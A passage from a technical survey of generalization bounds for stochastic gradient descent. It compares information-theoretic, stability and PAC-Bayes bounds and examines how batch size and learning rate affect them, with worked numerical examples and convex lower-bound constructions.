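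Neu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound improves with larger batches, although larger batches tend to do worse in practice. They also warn that Vₜ is a true variance only during the first pass, because in later epochs the parameters already depend on the examples in the minibatch. For example, once a network fits its training set, every minibatch gradient is close to zero, and Vₜ is the squared norm of ∇F(wₜ), whatever the batch size.

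### The best noise level and the effect of b and η

The sensitivity Γₜ grows as the noise accumulates, even late in training when the gradients are small. Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, removed Γₜ by using a cruder prediction. In every run, their observer predicts the average gradient E[gₜ], taken over all training sets and runs. The mean squared error of this prediction, E‖gₜ − E[gₜ]‖², is the gradient dispersion.

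The cruder prediction is worse at the start of training. In a test with 20 runs on a tenth of MNIST, the dispersion was at first much larger than Vₜ, but the difference became very small later on. The trajectory term is now at most

√( (R²/n) Σₜ ηₜ² E‖gₜ − E[gₜ]‖²/σₜ² )

and the flatness term is the same as before. With constant η and σ, let V be the average dispersion over the steps and let h measure the curvature, so that the flatness term is σ²Th/2. The sum of the two terms is smallest when

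σ³ = (Rη/h) √(V/(nT))

At this noise level the trajectory term is twice the flatness term, and the bound becomes

E[gap] ≤ (3/2) (R²η²T²Vh/n)^(1/3)

Wang and Mao assume that the noise does not lower the expected loss on new data, so h is the trace of the training loss's Hessian. Without this assumption, h is the curvature gap, the absolute difference between the Hessian traces on training data and new data. Either way, the formula omits changes in the loss beyond second order.

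Even with this isotropic noise, the bound does not always grow with the number of parameters. For linear regression with inputs of length one, the Hessian trace is 1 in any dimension, and the squared gradient norm is at most twice the loss. Wang and Mao therefore obtain a bound that depends only on η, T, n, R and the losses along the path. For a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, only the active units contribute to the bound.

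To see the effect of batch size, suppose that the dispersion comes entirely from minibatch noise, so that V = v/b. With K epochs, T = Kn/b, and the bound becomes

(3/2) (RηK)^(2/3) (nvh)^(1/3)/b

If v and h stay fixed, the bound scales as η^(2/3)/b. With R = 1/2, η = 0.1, K = 200, n = 50,000 and v = h = 1, the bound is 2.0 at batch size 128 and 0.25 at 1,024. Doubling b and η together leaves the noise scale unchanged but lowers the bound by 21%. With everything else fixed, the bound grows as n^(1/3), so more data lowers it only if v or h falls fast enough as n increases.

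Part of the dispersion comes from differences between runs, which a larger batch does not average out. The last row of the table shows the extreme case in which V does not depend on b. The first row shows the part of the earlier bound that comes from Γₜ.

| Bound | Order | Larger b, fixed steps T | Larger b, fixed epochs K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neu and colleagues, sensitivity part | RηTβ√(d/n) | No change | Falls like 1/b |
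| Wang and Mao, V = v/b | (RηT)^(2/3) (vh/(bn))^(1/3) | Falls like b^(−1/3) | Falls like 1/b |
| Wang and Mao, V independent of b | (RηT)^(2/3) (Vh/n)^(1/3) | No change | Falls like b^(−2/3) |

### Trajectory and flatness in early experiments

In practice, v and h depend on b and η, because these settings affect the path SGD takes. Wang and Mao measured this dependence in 2021 for a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. They trained each network until its average training loss fell below 0.0001, rather than for a fixed number of epochs or steps. A larger batch lowered the trajectory term and raised the flatness term. A larger learning rate also moved the two terms in opposite directions. The minimized bound multiplies the dispersion by the curvature, so whether it rises or falls depends on which of them changes by the larger factor.

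With b = 60 and a fixed learning rate, the bound followed the measured gap as the network's width and the share of random labels changed. The bound fell as the networks became wider, which bounds based on counting parameters cannot do.

The dispersion also showed when a network began to memorize noisy labels. It first fell while training and test accuracy rose together, then rose to a peak as the two accuracies diverged, and fell again as the network fitted the remaining labels. Wang and Mao used this pattern to limit memorization by shrinking any gradient that was longer than the one a set number of steps earlier. On MNIST with 20% random labels, test accuracy then stayed at about 80%, close to the best possible because the test labels were equally noisy. With clean labels, the method brought no significant improvement.

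They also tried to reduce the flatness term directly by adding the loss at randomly perturbed parameters to the training objective. With ten perturbations per step, this raised the test accuracy of the image network VGG16 from 72.2% to 75.1% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. The flatness term can therefore help guide training, even if the complete bound changes in the wrong direction as batch size varies.

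### A test on ResNet-18

In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the Wang–Mao bound with the generalization gap of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For each combination of batch size and learning rate, they trained six networks from the same initial weights, each on a different sixth of the training images. Every network trained for 200 epochs with momentum 0.9. They left out networks that classified fewer than 95% of their training images correctly, which removes the clearest cases of undertraining. They measured the gap in cross-entropy loss, capping the loss at about 28 to keep it sub-Gaussian.

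As the batch size fell, the measured gap fell but the bound rose. The flatness term followed the gap to some extent, but the trajectory term rose and outweighed it. With the number of epochs fixed, smaller batches mean more steps, and the trajectory term sums the squared gradient deviations over every step.

Much of this sum is unnecessary, because SGD's noisy steps partly cancel each other. Neu and colleagues had already proved a bound that depends only on the final parameters. In the slightly tighter form that Peng and colleagues use, the trajectory term is

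√(R²D²/(ns²)), where D² = E‖W − E[W]‖²

Here s² is the variance of noise added once, at the end of training, and D² is the spread of the final parameters over independent training sets and runs. Minimizing over s gives the bound (3/2)(R²D²h/n)^(1/3), which does not explicitly depend on T or b.

Neu and colleagues expected this bound to be much weaker than their main theorem, but they compared the two after replacing D² with a sum over steps, which discards the cancellation. In the ResNet-18 experiments, the trajectory term shrank from around 1 to around 0.01. The spread D² hardly changed with the batch size, so the flatness term determined the trend. At large learning rates, the bound now fell along with the gap as batches became smaller. Larger learning rates still increased the trajectory term because they moved the final parameters of different runs further apart.

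### Perturbations that depend on the whole run

Virtual noise has to be independent of the run, so its strength in a given direction can't depend on whether that direction is flat or steep for a particular network. Peng and colleagues work around this restriction by moving the final parameters by a vector ΔG before adding Gaussian noise. The vector may depend on the training set, the order of the minibatches and the entire path, and they call the resulting path an omniscient trajectory. If ΔG brings the final parameters of different runs closer together, those parameters carry less information about the training set. Moving the parameters along flat directions hardly changes the loss.

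The bound has three parts:

E[gap] ≤ √( (R²/(ns²)) E‖W + ΔG − E[W]‖² ) + penalty + flatness term

The penalty is the expected change that ΔG causes in the training loss minus the change it causes in the loss on new data. The flatness term is the same difference for the Gaussian noise when it is added to W + ΔG.

Peng and colleagues choose the move ΔG by approximating the loss as quadratic around W. In a direction with curvature a, a fraction a/(a + 2λC) of the distance to the average run remains after the move, apart from a correction for gradients. C depends on n, R and the Hessian trace, and λ sets the weight given to reducing the trajectory term. They tried λ = 1, 1,000 and 10⁹.

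At λ = 10⁹, the bound was only a few percent above the measured gap. Both rose with the batch size and fell with the learning rate, and the bound also followed the gap across changes in label noise, width, depth and weight decay. The trajectory term was about 10⁻⁸.

However, this close agreement is almost automatic. When λ = 10⁹, 2λC is far larger than any curvature in the network, so ΔG moves the parameters nearly all the way to E[W] in every direction. E[W] does not depend on the particular training set, so its training loss and its loss on new data are equal on average. In this limit, the trajectory term vanishes and the penalty becomes the gap itself, E[F(W) − F_S(W)], so the bound holds trivially. Peng and colleagues evaluate both the penalty and the gap on test data, so the two should match closely.

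They note that nearly all of the bound comes from the penalty, and they regard its dependence on new data as the main limitation. Computing the bound requires several separate training sets, a validation set for choosing ΔG, and a test set for the penalty and the curvature. With that much held-out data, one could measure the generalization gap directly.

The tiny trajectory term is more informative about SGD than the total. After the move, it is roughly the spread of the runs weighted by curvature, so differences between runs along flat directions add little to it. The term fell as the batch size fell, unlike the trajectory term of Wang and Mao. It still rose with the learning rate, and Peng and colleagues suspect that this is because the wider spread of the runs outweighs the gain in flatness.

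To make the comparison fairer, they also gave the older bounds access to new data. The Hessian trace was orders of magnitude larger on new data than on training data. This made the flatness term negative, so adding more and more noise would push the bound to minus infinity. They attribute this to the second-order approximation. The best noise level for the Wang–Mao bound had an average variance of about 0.000015 per step. Over 10,000 steps, the noise added to each weight accumulates to a standard deviation of about 0.4, many times the size of a typical weight in such a network. A quadratic approximation is unlikely to hold over that distance. The Wang–Mao values computed from training data alone use the same approximation, so they are not guarantees for ResNet-18 either. With the omniscient trajectory, the corresponding standard deviation was about 0.001.

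For full-batch gradient descent on convex, Lipschitz problems, moving the parameters in this way gives a bound of order 1/√n, whereas earlier information bounds do not shrink as n grows. The next section explains this result.

### Noise that adapts to the past

Gaussian noise can also differ in strength between directions without any knowledge of the individual run. Neu and colleagues allow any covariance fixed in advance. Suppose that direction i has gradient variance cᵢ and curvature hᵢ, with sums v and h, and that both stay roughly constant during training. Noise is most useful where cᵢ is large and most costly where hᵢ is large. The best variance is proportional to √(cᵢ/hᵢ), and in the minimized bound it replaces vh by

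(Σᵢ √(cᵢhᵢ))²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most vh, with equality if gradient variance is proportional to curvature. Changing the shape of the noise therefore helps only if gradient variance and curvature are concentrated in different directions, and it does not change the power of b in the bound.

The flat and steep directions change during training and are not known in advance, so it would help to let the noise depend on the path so far. Neu and colleagues left this extension open in 2021. Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, allows the covariance at each step to depend on all earlier parameters, minibatches and gradients, but not on current or future randomness. For example, the covariance could follow a running average of squared gradients like the one the Adam optimizer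 uses. Given the past, the noise at the next step is still Gaussian, so the information bound for a single step still holds.

The difficulty arises when adding up the steps. The proof compares each noisy step with a prediction that must not use the training set. If the covariance depends on past gradients, it depends on the training set too, and the strength of the noise can itself reveal information. The prediction generally has to use a different covariance, and the bound then includes the KL divergence between the two Gaussians as an extra cost. If the actual variance is r times the predicted one in all d coordinates, the cost per step is

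(d/2)(r − 1 − log r) nats

For a network with 1.65 million parameters, a mismatch of 10% adds about 3,900 nats in a single step. At n = 50,000, guaranteeing a generalization gap of at most 0.1 requires a total of at most 1,000 nats over the whole run. Staying within that limit for 100,000 steps would require a typical mismatch below about 0.016%, even if the gradients carried no information about the data.

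The covariance term is zero if the observer can work out the covariance without the training set. According to Partohaghighi, this is possible for a schedule fixed in advance, for a covariance based on public information, and for one that depends only on the part of the noisy path already observed. A running average of the real gradients does not automatically qualify, because those gradients can be recovered only approximately from the noisy path. Even when the covariance term is zero, the trajectory term includes the deviation of the minibatch gradients, so a larger batch still gives a smaller bound for a given path and noise schedule.

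## Convex problems that show the limits of both kinds of bound

Convex problems can show whether a large bound comes from a loose proof or a real danger of overfitting, because theorists know the lowest excess risk that any algorithm can guarantee on them.

The usual setting is stochastic convex optimization, where the parameters stay within a ball of radius R and the loss on every example is convex and L-Lipschitz. The loss may have kinks, as the hinge loss does. At a kink, SGD uses a subgradient, which is the slope of any line or plane that touches the graph there without rising above it.

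Nemirovsky and Yudin proved in 1983 that no algorithm can guarantee an excess risk below the order of LR/√n. One pass of SGD reaches this rate in any number of dimensions. Every step of the first pass uses a fresh example, so it follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss. The average of the iterates then has an expected excess risk of at most

R²/(2ηn) + ηL²/2

which equals LR/√n at η = R/(L√n). This proof never uses the generalization gap. Stability and information bounds do, and they have trouble reaching the same rate.

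### Stability when the loss has kinks

For a smooth convex loss and a small enough learning rate, a step on a shared example never increases the distance between two runs. If the loss has a kink, the distance can grow. Suppose the loss is |w|, the learning rate is 0.01, and the two runs are at 0.001 and −0.001. After one step they are at −0.009 and 0.009, so the distance between them has grown from 0.002 to 0.018.

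Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, limited this effect by following the squared distance. If the runs are at w and w′ and use subgradients g and g′ of the same function, the squared distance changes by

−2η(g − g′)·(w − w′) + η²‖g − g′‖²

Convexity ensures that the first part is never positive, and the second is at most 4η²L². After T steps, kinks alone can therefore produce a distance of at most 2ηL√T. Adding the effect of the replaced example gives

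E[gap] ≤ 2L²η√T + 4L²ηT/n

The ηT/n term matches the smooth bound up to a factor of two, and the η√T term comes from the points where the loss is not differentiable. For one pass (T = n) with the standard step size η = R/(L√n), the η√T term alone is 2LR. The loss varies by at most 2LR over the ball, so the bound is vacuous.

Smaller steps and longer training can fix this. From here on, L = R = 1 unless stated otherwise. For an excess risk of order 1/√n, η√T must be at most of order 1/√n. The optimization error is of order 1/(ηT), so ηT must also be at least of order √n. Together, these conditions require T to be at least of order n², the number of steps that Lei and Ying needed for losses with kinks. For n = 50,000 and b = 1, this means 50,000 epochs at a learning rate of about 0.00000009.

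The argument also covers minibatches, and as in the smooth case, the bound does not depend on the batch size b when the number of steps is fixed. When the number of epochs K is fixed instead, the bound is 2L²η√(Kn/b) + 4L²ηK/b, which decreases as b grows.

Bassily and colleagues also proved that their stability bounds are the best possible up to constant factors when there are enough parameters. Their example uses the loss max(0, largest coordinate of w). A run that starts at zero stays there, because zero is a valid subgradient. In the second run, one training example is replaced with one that pushes every coordinate slightly above zero. Each later step then lowers one coordinate by η, and after T steps the two runs are about η√T apart. Both runs still end at parameters that perform equally well on new data, so SGD is unstable here without overfitting.

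### Full-batch gradient descent can overfit

Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, turned this instability into overfitting for full-batch gradient descent. They proved that its excess risk can be at least of order

min(η√T + 1/(ηT), 1)

Every example in their construction is a string of d random bits. If d is at least 32T·2ⁿ, many coordinates are zero in all n training examples, and Amir and colleagues call these the bad coordinates. The loss has three parts:

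- A penalty applies to movement along any coordinate where the example has a one. On the training set it ignores the bad coordinates, but about half of all new examples penalize each of them.
- A tiny linear term pushes the bad coordinates up and all others down, on average over the training set.
- A maximum like the one in Bassily and colleagues' example then lowers one bad coordinate by η at every step.

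After T steps, about T bad coordinates are at −η, so the parameters have moved about η√T. The expected loss has risen by an amount of the same order.

For example, take n = T = 50,000 and η = 0.0015. The losses in the construction are 3-Lipschitz, so one pass of SGD with b = 1 has an expected excess risk of at most 0.013, while full-batch descent with the same learning rate and number of steps has an expected excess risk of at least 0.021. Switching from SGD to full-batch descent raises b/η from about 670 to about 33 million and worsens performance on new data at a fixed number of steps, as in the experiments. In this case the algorithm itself fails. But full-batch descent also uses every example 50,000 times, while SGD uses each example once.

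With an added penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² and a standard schedule of decreasing step sizes, the excess risk after T steps can still be of order 1/(λ√T) + λ. Reaching an excess risk of ε then takes about 1/ε⁴ steps, the same as without the penalty.

### Overfitting from the second pass

SGD has the same weakness once it starts to reuse examples. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved the lower bound above for SGD with b = 1 and two or more passes, in any order of the examples. With η = 1/√n, the excess risk is of the optimal order after one pass. After a second pass, it can be as large as a constant that does not shrink with n. In outline, the construction works as follows:

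1. Take at least 2ⁿ vectors that point in clearly different directions. A space whose dimension is proportional to n has room for them. Each example is a random subset that includes every vector with probability 1/2.
2. The loss on an example is high if w points towards a vector in its subset. A given vector is missing from all n training examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so with probability of at least 63% there is some vector that none of them contains. Parameters that point towards it have the lowest possible training loss but a high loss on half of all new examples.
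3. A second term with kinks controls where SGD goes. During the first pass, SGD hardly moves, but tiny changes in the parameters record which examples it has used.
4. From the second pass on, the subgradients depend on this record and lead SGD to the missing vector.

The overfitting cannot start earlier because SGD's path cannot depend on examples it has not yet used. If SGD instead picks examples at random with replacement, the same lower bound holds after about n log n steps, when it has probably used every training example.

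The construction needs the kinks in its loss. For a smooth convex loss, the earlier stability bound 2L²ηK limits the gap after two passes to 0.018 when n = 50,000 and η = 1/√n, provided β is at most 447. The construction also needs a dimension d that grows with n, because every minimizer of the training loss does well on new data when n is much larger than d. It uses 512n + 1 parameters.

The theorem describes how excess risk scales with the sample size n, not how large it is at realistic sample sizes. For 34 or more epochs, the constant in the proof is about 0.00004, so the lower bound exceeds 1/√n only when n is above about 570 million. The true excess risk may be much larger than the bound.

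Stability arguments give matching upper bounds, so the computation each method needs in the worst case is known up to constants. The table gives the order of the computation needed to reach an excess risk of ε with about 1/ε² training examples.

| Method | Steps | Single-example gradients for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with b = 1, one pass | 1/ε² | 10⁴ |
| SGD with b = 1, two or more passes | 1/ε⁴ | 10⁸ |
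| Full-batch gradient descent | 1/ε⁴ | 10¹² |

For a fixed number of steps, SGD therefore has a better guarantee than full-batch descent only during its first pass over the data. Most experiments on batch size train for many epochs, so this advantage cannot explain their results. For a fixed number of epochs K, the best learning rate gives a worst-case excess risk of order T^(−1/4), where T is the number of steps. With K = 200 and n = 50,000, this is about 0.02 for b = 1 and 0.27 for b = n, ignoring constants. The risk is higher for the full batch because it takes only 200 steps.

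Stability bounds can fail to explain why SGD works even when it makes only one pass over the data. Vansover-Hager and colleagues give an example in which one pass with η = 1/√n achieves optimal excess risk but leaves the training loss well above its minimum. The model does worse on its training data than on new data, and this negative generalization gap does not shrink as n grows. A stability bound limits the gap in both directions, so it cannot be small here.

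### Gradient descent that information bounds cannot explain

Information-theoretic bounds can stay large even when the generalization gap is small. In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) first adapted these bounds to Lipschitz losses, where the gap is at most LR√(2I(W;S)/n) and also at most LR√(8CMI/n). They then applied full-batch gradient descent to a variant of Amir and colleagues' problem, with T = 2n² and η = 1/(n√(5n)). With such small steps, the stability bound guarantees a gap of at most order 1/√n. But CMI is at least of order n and I(W;S) is at least of order n³, so neither information-theoretic bound shrinks as n grows.

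CMI is large because the final parameters W show which example in each pair was used for training. Bad coordinates of W end up at about −η and all others stay much closer to zero, so the bad coordinates can be read off from W. The training example in each pair has zeros at all the bad coordinates, while the other example almost certainly has a one in at least one of them, because there are about n² bad coordinates.

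Gaussian noise could hide the list only if it were about as large as η in every coordinate. For n = 20, the construction has η = 0.005 and about 629 million coordinates. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 in each coordinate would move the parameters by about 125, although they lie in a ball of radius 1. Haghifam and colleagues prove that no noise level works for large n, because the noise either leaves the information almost intact or changes the loss by a constant.

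Their result includes the full size of the changes in training loss and expected loss. The virtual-noise bounds for SGD include only the difference between the two changes, which can be much smaller. But Haghifam and colleagues point out that this version becomes circular as the noise grows. In the limit of infinite noise, the information term vanishes and the difference equals the generalization gap, so the bound only shows that the gap is at most itself.

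PAC-Bayes bounds based on Gaussian noise and bounds that treat examples one at a time also fail on this problem, even though gradient descent works on it. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) note in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* that KL divergence depends only on the ratio of two densities and ignores the distance between parameters. Here the parameters reveal the training set through shifts so small that they hardly affect the loss. Stability measures distance, so it gives the right rate.

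### What an accurate learner has to reveal

*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) shows that any algorithm that learns well must reveal some information about its training sample. For any algorithm that guarantees an excess risk of ε < 1/54 from n examples, there is a data distribution for which I(W;S) is at least of order d/(ε⁵n⁶), up to logarithmic factors. At the optimal rate, this lower bound is of order d/n^(7/2).

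The proof uses the loss ‖w − z‖², where each coordinate of z is ±1/√d with an unknown bias. The best w is the mean of z, so an accurate learner has to estimate the biases. Each estimate reveals a little information about the examples, and this information adds up over the d coordinates.

This loss is smooth, strongly convex and easy to learn. Uniform convergence limits its generalization gap to order 1/√n in any dimension. Livni concludes that information bounds are weak even on this problem because the information grows with d. This applies to the version of the bound that assumes only a bounded loss. Since the coordinates of z are independent, the loss at any fixed w in the unit ball is sub-Gaussian with R = 2/√d. A learner that returns the average of the examples reveals about d/(2n) nats about each one. The single-example bound √(2R²I(W;zᵢ)) is then 2/√n, which does not depend on d. Livni's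 theorem therefore shows that an accurate learner must reveal a lot of information about its examples, but it does not rule out a good information bound for this problem.

I(W;S) can also be large when the learner has memorized only one example, because a single string of d random signs can hold 0.69d nats. CMI is a better guide to how many examples the learner has memorized, since each pair contributes at most log 2 nats. A learner can keep CMI low by ignoring most of its data. If it trains on only √n of its n examples, CMI is at most of order √n and the bound is of order n^(−1/4). Livni asked whether any algorithm could have a lower CMI than this and still reach the optimal excess risk.

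Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that for every learner with excess risk at most ε, there is some distribution on which its conditional mutual information (CMI) is at least of order 1/ε², or 1/ε if the loss is strongly convex. The best learners need only about that many examples, so their CMI is of order n, the number of examples, and the CMI bound does not shrink as n grows.

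For the same problems, Attias and colleagues construct a membership-inference attack that identifies on the order of 1/ε² training examples with high confidence and rarely misclassifies an example from outside the training set. Any learner that needs as few examples as possible must therefore memorize a constant fraction of them on some problems.

These learners do well on new data despite the memorization, but proving this through CMI requires many more examples. To guarantee an excess risk of order ε, one can collect about 1/ε⁴ examples and train on only 1/ε² of them. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that means collecting 100 million examples when 10,000 are enough to solve the problem.

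### Combining information with stability

Peng and colleagues obtained the right rate for gradient descent by applying their omniscient trajectory, which moves the final parameters by an amount that can depend on the whole run, to one training example at a time. For example i, they move W to its average over all possible values of that example, with the other n − 1 examples fixed. The moved parameters reveal nothing further about example i to someone who knows the others, so the information term is zero. What remains is the cost of the move:

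E[gap] ≤ (2L/n) Σᵢ E‖W − E[W | all examples except i]‖

The distance on the right is at most the average distance between two runs that differ in example i. Inserting the stability result of Bassily and colleagues gives

E[gap] ≤ 8L²(η√T + ηT/n)

The bound is 16/√n when L = 1, T = n² and η = n^(−3/2). It therefore has the optimal rate on the problem of Haghifam and colleagues, where the earlier information bounds stay constant as n grows. According to Peng and colleagues, Wang and Mao had already handled that problem by adding stability to CMI bounds, but in a more complicated form.

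The theorem of Attias and colleagues still holds, because W contains as much information about the training set as before. The moved parameters contain less, but no learning algorithm could return them, because computing them requires knowing the data distribution. Peng and colleagues describe this as a way around the conflict between accuracy and low information, since a learner that memorizes a lot can be close to an idealized one that does not. They have only partly extended the idea to other accurate learners, and the extension requires that the optimization error vanish.

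This proof relies entirely on stability. Its bound is a constant multiple of the one from 2020, so it is also vacuous for one pass with η = 1/√n. Like the 2020 bound, it does not change with batch size at a fixed number of steps, and it decreases with larger batches at a fixed number of epochs.

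## Gradient noise and bounds that grow with the ratio of batch size to learning rate

The formulas so far for the generalization gap either ignore the batch size or fall as b/η rises. In *Control Batch Size and Learning Rate to Generalize Well*, He, Liu and Tao (2019) proved a bound that rises with this ratio, which seems to match the experiments. They treat the final parameters as a random draw from the distribution that minibatch noise produces around a minimum. A higher ratio makes this distribution narrower and the bound larger.

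### From minibatch noise to a diffusion

As before, minibatch noise has a covariance of about C/b, where C is the covariance of single-example gradients. Let s = ηt be the summed step size after t steps. While s grows by a small amount ds, the parameters drift by −∇F_S(w) ds, and the noise adds a random displacement with covariance (η/b)C ds. For small steps, SGD therefore resembles the diffusion

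dw = −∇F_S(w) ds + √(η/b) C^(1/2) dB

where B is Brownian motion, a random path whose changes over separate intervals are independent Gaussians with variance equal to the length of the interval. Apart from the definition of s, the batch size and learning rate appear only in the noise scale η/b.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, used this diffusion to work out where SGD settles. Suppose the training loss is quadratic around a minimum ŵ, with Hessian A, and C is constant. The pull towards ŵ is then proportional to the distance from it, which makes the diffusion an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. In the long run, its distribution is a Gaussian with centre ŵ and a covariance Σ that solves

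ΣA + AΣ = (η/b)C

The left side is the rate at which the pull reduces the spread, and the right side is the rate at which noise adds to it.

With a single parameter, we can find the answer without the diffusion. Let the curvature be a and the noise variance c/b. One step multiplies the distance from ŵ by 1 − ηa and adds noise of variance η²c/b. The variance v stops changing when v = (1 − ηa)²v + η²c/b, so

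v = ηc/(ba(2 − ηa)) ≈ (η/b) c/(2a)

where the approximation is the diffusion's answer. For a = c = 1, b = 128 and η = 0.1, the exact variance is 0.00041 and the diffusion gives 0.00039. Doubling b and η leaves the diffusion's value unchanged but raises the exact one to 0.00043. The noise also raises the average training loss by av/2, or about (η/b)c/4. The curvature cancels because a steeper minimum keeps the parameters closer but penalizes each displacement more.

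Mandt and colleagues found that the predicted and measured covariances matched closely in a linear regression on wine-quality data. They also showed that momentum rescales Σ without changing its shape. If each step carries over a fraction m of the previous one, η/b becomes η/((1 − m)b), which is ten times as large when m = 0.9. *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD* (2026) proves that, for independent noise of fixed covariance, the linear recursion approaches the stationary Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process as the learning rate shrinks.

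### The PAC-Bayes bound

Let P be a prior that we fix before seeing the training set. In the version of the PAC-Bayes bound that He and Tao (2020), in *Recent advances in deep learning theory*, give, every distribution Q over parameters then satisfies

F(Q) − F_S(Q) ≤ √((KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ))/(2(n − 1)))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where F(Q) and F_S(Q) are averages over Q and the loss lies in [0,1]. Q may depend on the training data, and the KL divergence is the price of adapting it to them.

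He and colleagues take the stationary Gaussian as Q. The terms of their bound are those of a prior with the same centre and variance 1 in each of the d coordinates, for which

KL(Q‖P) = ½(tr Σ − log det Σ − d)

The trace adds up the variances along the principal axes of Σ, and log det Σ adds up their logarithms. If Σ and A share the same axes, then Σ = (η/2b)CA⁻¹, and the gap is at most the square root of

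[(η/2b) tr(CA⁻¹) + d log(2b/η) − log det(CA⁻¹) − d + 2 log(1/δ) + 2 log n + 4] / (4n − 2)

He et al. state the condition on the axes as symmetry of A and Σ, which always holds, but the formula requires A and Σ to commute. Even if they do not commute, the bound depends on b/η in the same way, because Σ is always η/b times a matrix that contains neither b nor η.

As b/η rises, the first term falls and d log(2b/η) rises. The second effect is stronger if

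d > tr(CA⁻¹)η/(2b)

The right side equals tr Σ, so the condition means that the average variance of the parameters is below 1, the variance of the prior. He et al. justify the condition on the grounds that neural networks have many parameters.

A coordinate with variance v contributes ½(v − 1 − log v) nats to the KL divergence. The contribution is zero at v = 1 and grows without limit as v shrinks, by about 0.35 nats for each halving. Doubling b/η halves every variance, which moves Q further from the prior and raises the bound.

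For a sense of the size, take C = A, d = 1.7 million and n = 50,000, roughly a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Every parameter then has variance η/(2b). Without the small logarithmic terms, the bound is

| b/η | Variance of each parameter | KL divergence in nats | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.00625 | 3.5 million | 5.9 |
| 32,000 | 0.000016 | 8.6 million | 9.3 |

These ratios are the smallest and largest in He and colleagues' experiments, and the bound is vacuous at both. As with mutual information, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires a KL divergence of at most 1,000 nats, or 0.0006 per parameter. To meet that limit, the variances would have to be within about 5% of 1, and noise that strong would destroy the trained network.

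### The width of the prior decides the direction

PAC-Bayes theory allows prior variances other than 1. With a prior variance of s², the bound rises with b/η only while ds² > tr Σ. If s² is 1/64,000, the variance of the SGD distribution at the highest ratio, the same calculation gives 58 at b/η = 80 and almost zero at 32,000. The bound now falls as b/η rises, although only the prior variance has changed.

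Even with unit variance, the bound is smallest at an impractical setting. For C = A, the minimum is at b/η = 0.5, where the learning rate is twice the batch size. By contrast, Smith and Le (2017) found experimentally that, at a fixed learning rate, test accuracy peaks at an intermediate batch size.

*A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent* (London, 2017) places the prior and posterior on the order in which SGD picks its examples, rather than on the parameters. If SGD picks examples uniformly, the two distributions are equal and the divergence is zero. The rest of the bound grows with the stability parameter, which is at most 2L²η(log T + 1)/n for a convex loss with b = 1 and steps of at most η/t. The bound therefore falls as b/η rises, so the PAC-Bayes framework does not by itself produce the experimental trend.

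### What the assumptions remove

NeurIPS (2019), which published the theorem, asked in its meta-review for more justification of some of the theorem's assumptions. Each of these assumptions removes from the bound something that matters for real networks.

Assuming that the gradient noise is Gaussian with constant covariance gives the closed formula for Σ and with it the term d log(2b/η). He et al. justify the Gaussian shape by applying the central limit theorem when n is much larger than b, but the theorem requires b itself to be large, since the noise is an average over b gradients. In practice the shape seems to matter little. *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens* (Wang and Mao, 2022) replaced minibatch noise with Gaussian noise that had the same changing covariance, and VGG-11 and ResNet-18 performed much as they did with SGD.

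The assumption of constant covariance is harder to defend. If a network fits every training example exactly, all single-example gradients are zero at the minimum, and so is C. Suppose example i has loss hᵢw²/2, where the hᵢ have mean 1 and variance 1. With b = 16 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies the mean square of w by 0.81, so the distribution shrinks to a point. The KL divergence, and therefore the bound, becomes infinite at any ratio b/η for which SGD converges.

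Normalization layers cause a different problem, because they make the output independent of the length of the weight vector. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, study networks in which this holds for all the weights. The noise covariance is then proportional to 1/‖w‖², and the length settles only if there is weight decay. For a fixed learning rate η, weight decay λ and noise of variance σ² in every direction, the temperature that governs the direction of the weights is √(ηλσ²/(2(d − 1))), which is proportional to √(λη/b) because σ² is proportional to 1/b. More minibatch noise still spreads the distribution, but the temperature grows only as the square root of η/b, and it depends on weight decay in the same way as on the learning rate.

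The bound doesn't depend on the number of steps T or epochs K because it assumes that training reaches a stationary state. In a direction of curvature a, the initial distance from the minimum shrinks by the factor exp(−aηT), and over K epochs ηT = Kn/(b/η). For K = 200 and n = 50,000, ηT is 125,000 when b/η is 80 but only about 313 when b/η is 32,000. At the higher ratio, a run still keeps 73% of its initial distance in a direction with curvature 0.001. In a flat direction, the variance after K epochs is cKn(η/b)², so it falls by a factor of four when b/η doubles. The divergence from a wide prior would then rise even faster with b/η than the theorem states. If the number of steps is fixed instead, the variance is cη²T/b, which is not a function of b/η alone.

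*Effect of Random Learning Rate* (2024) constructs a stationary distribution for SGD with a random learning rate on non-convex losses. This guarantee does not cover ordinary SGD run for a few hundred epochs.

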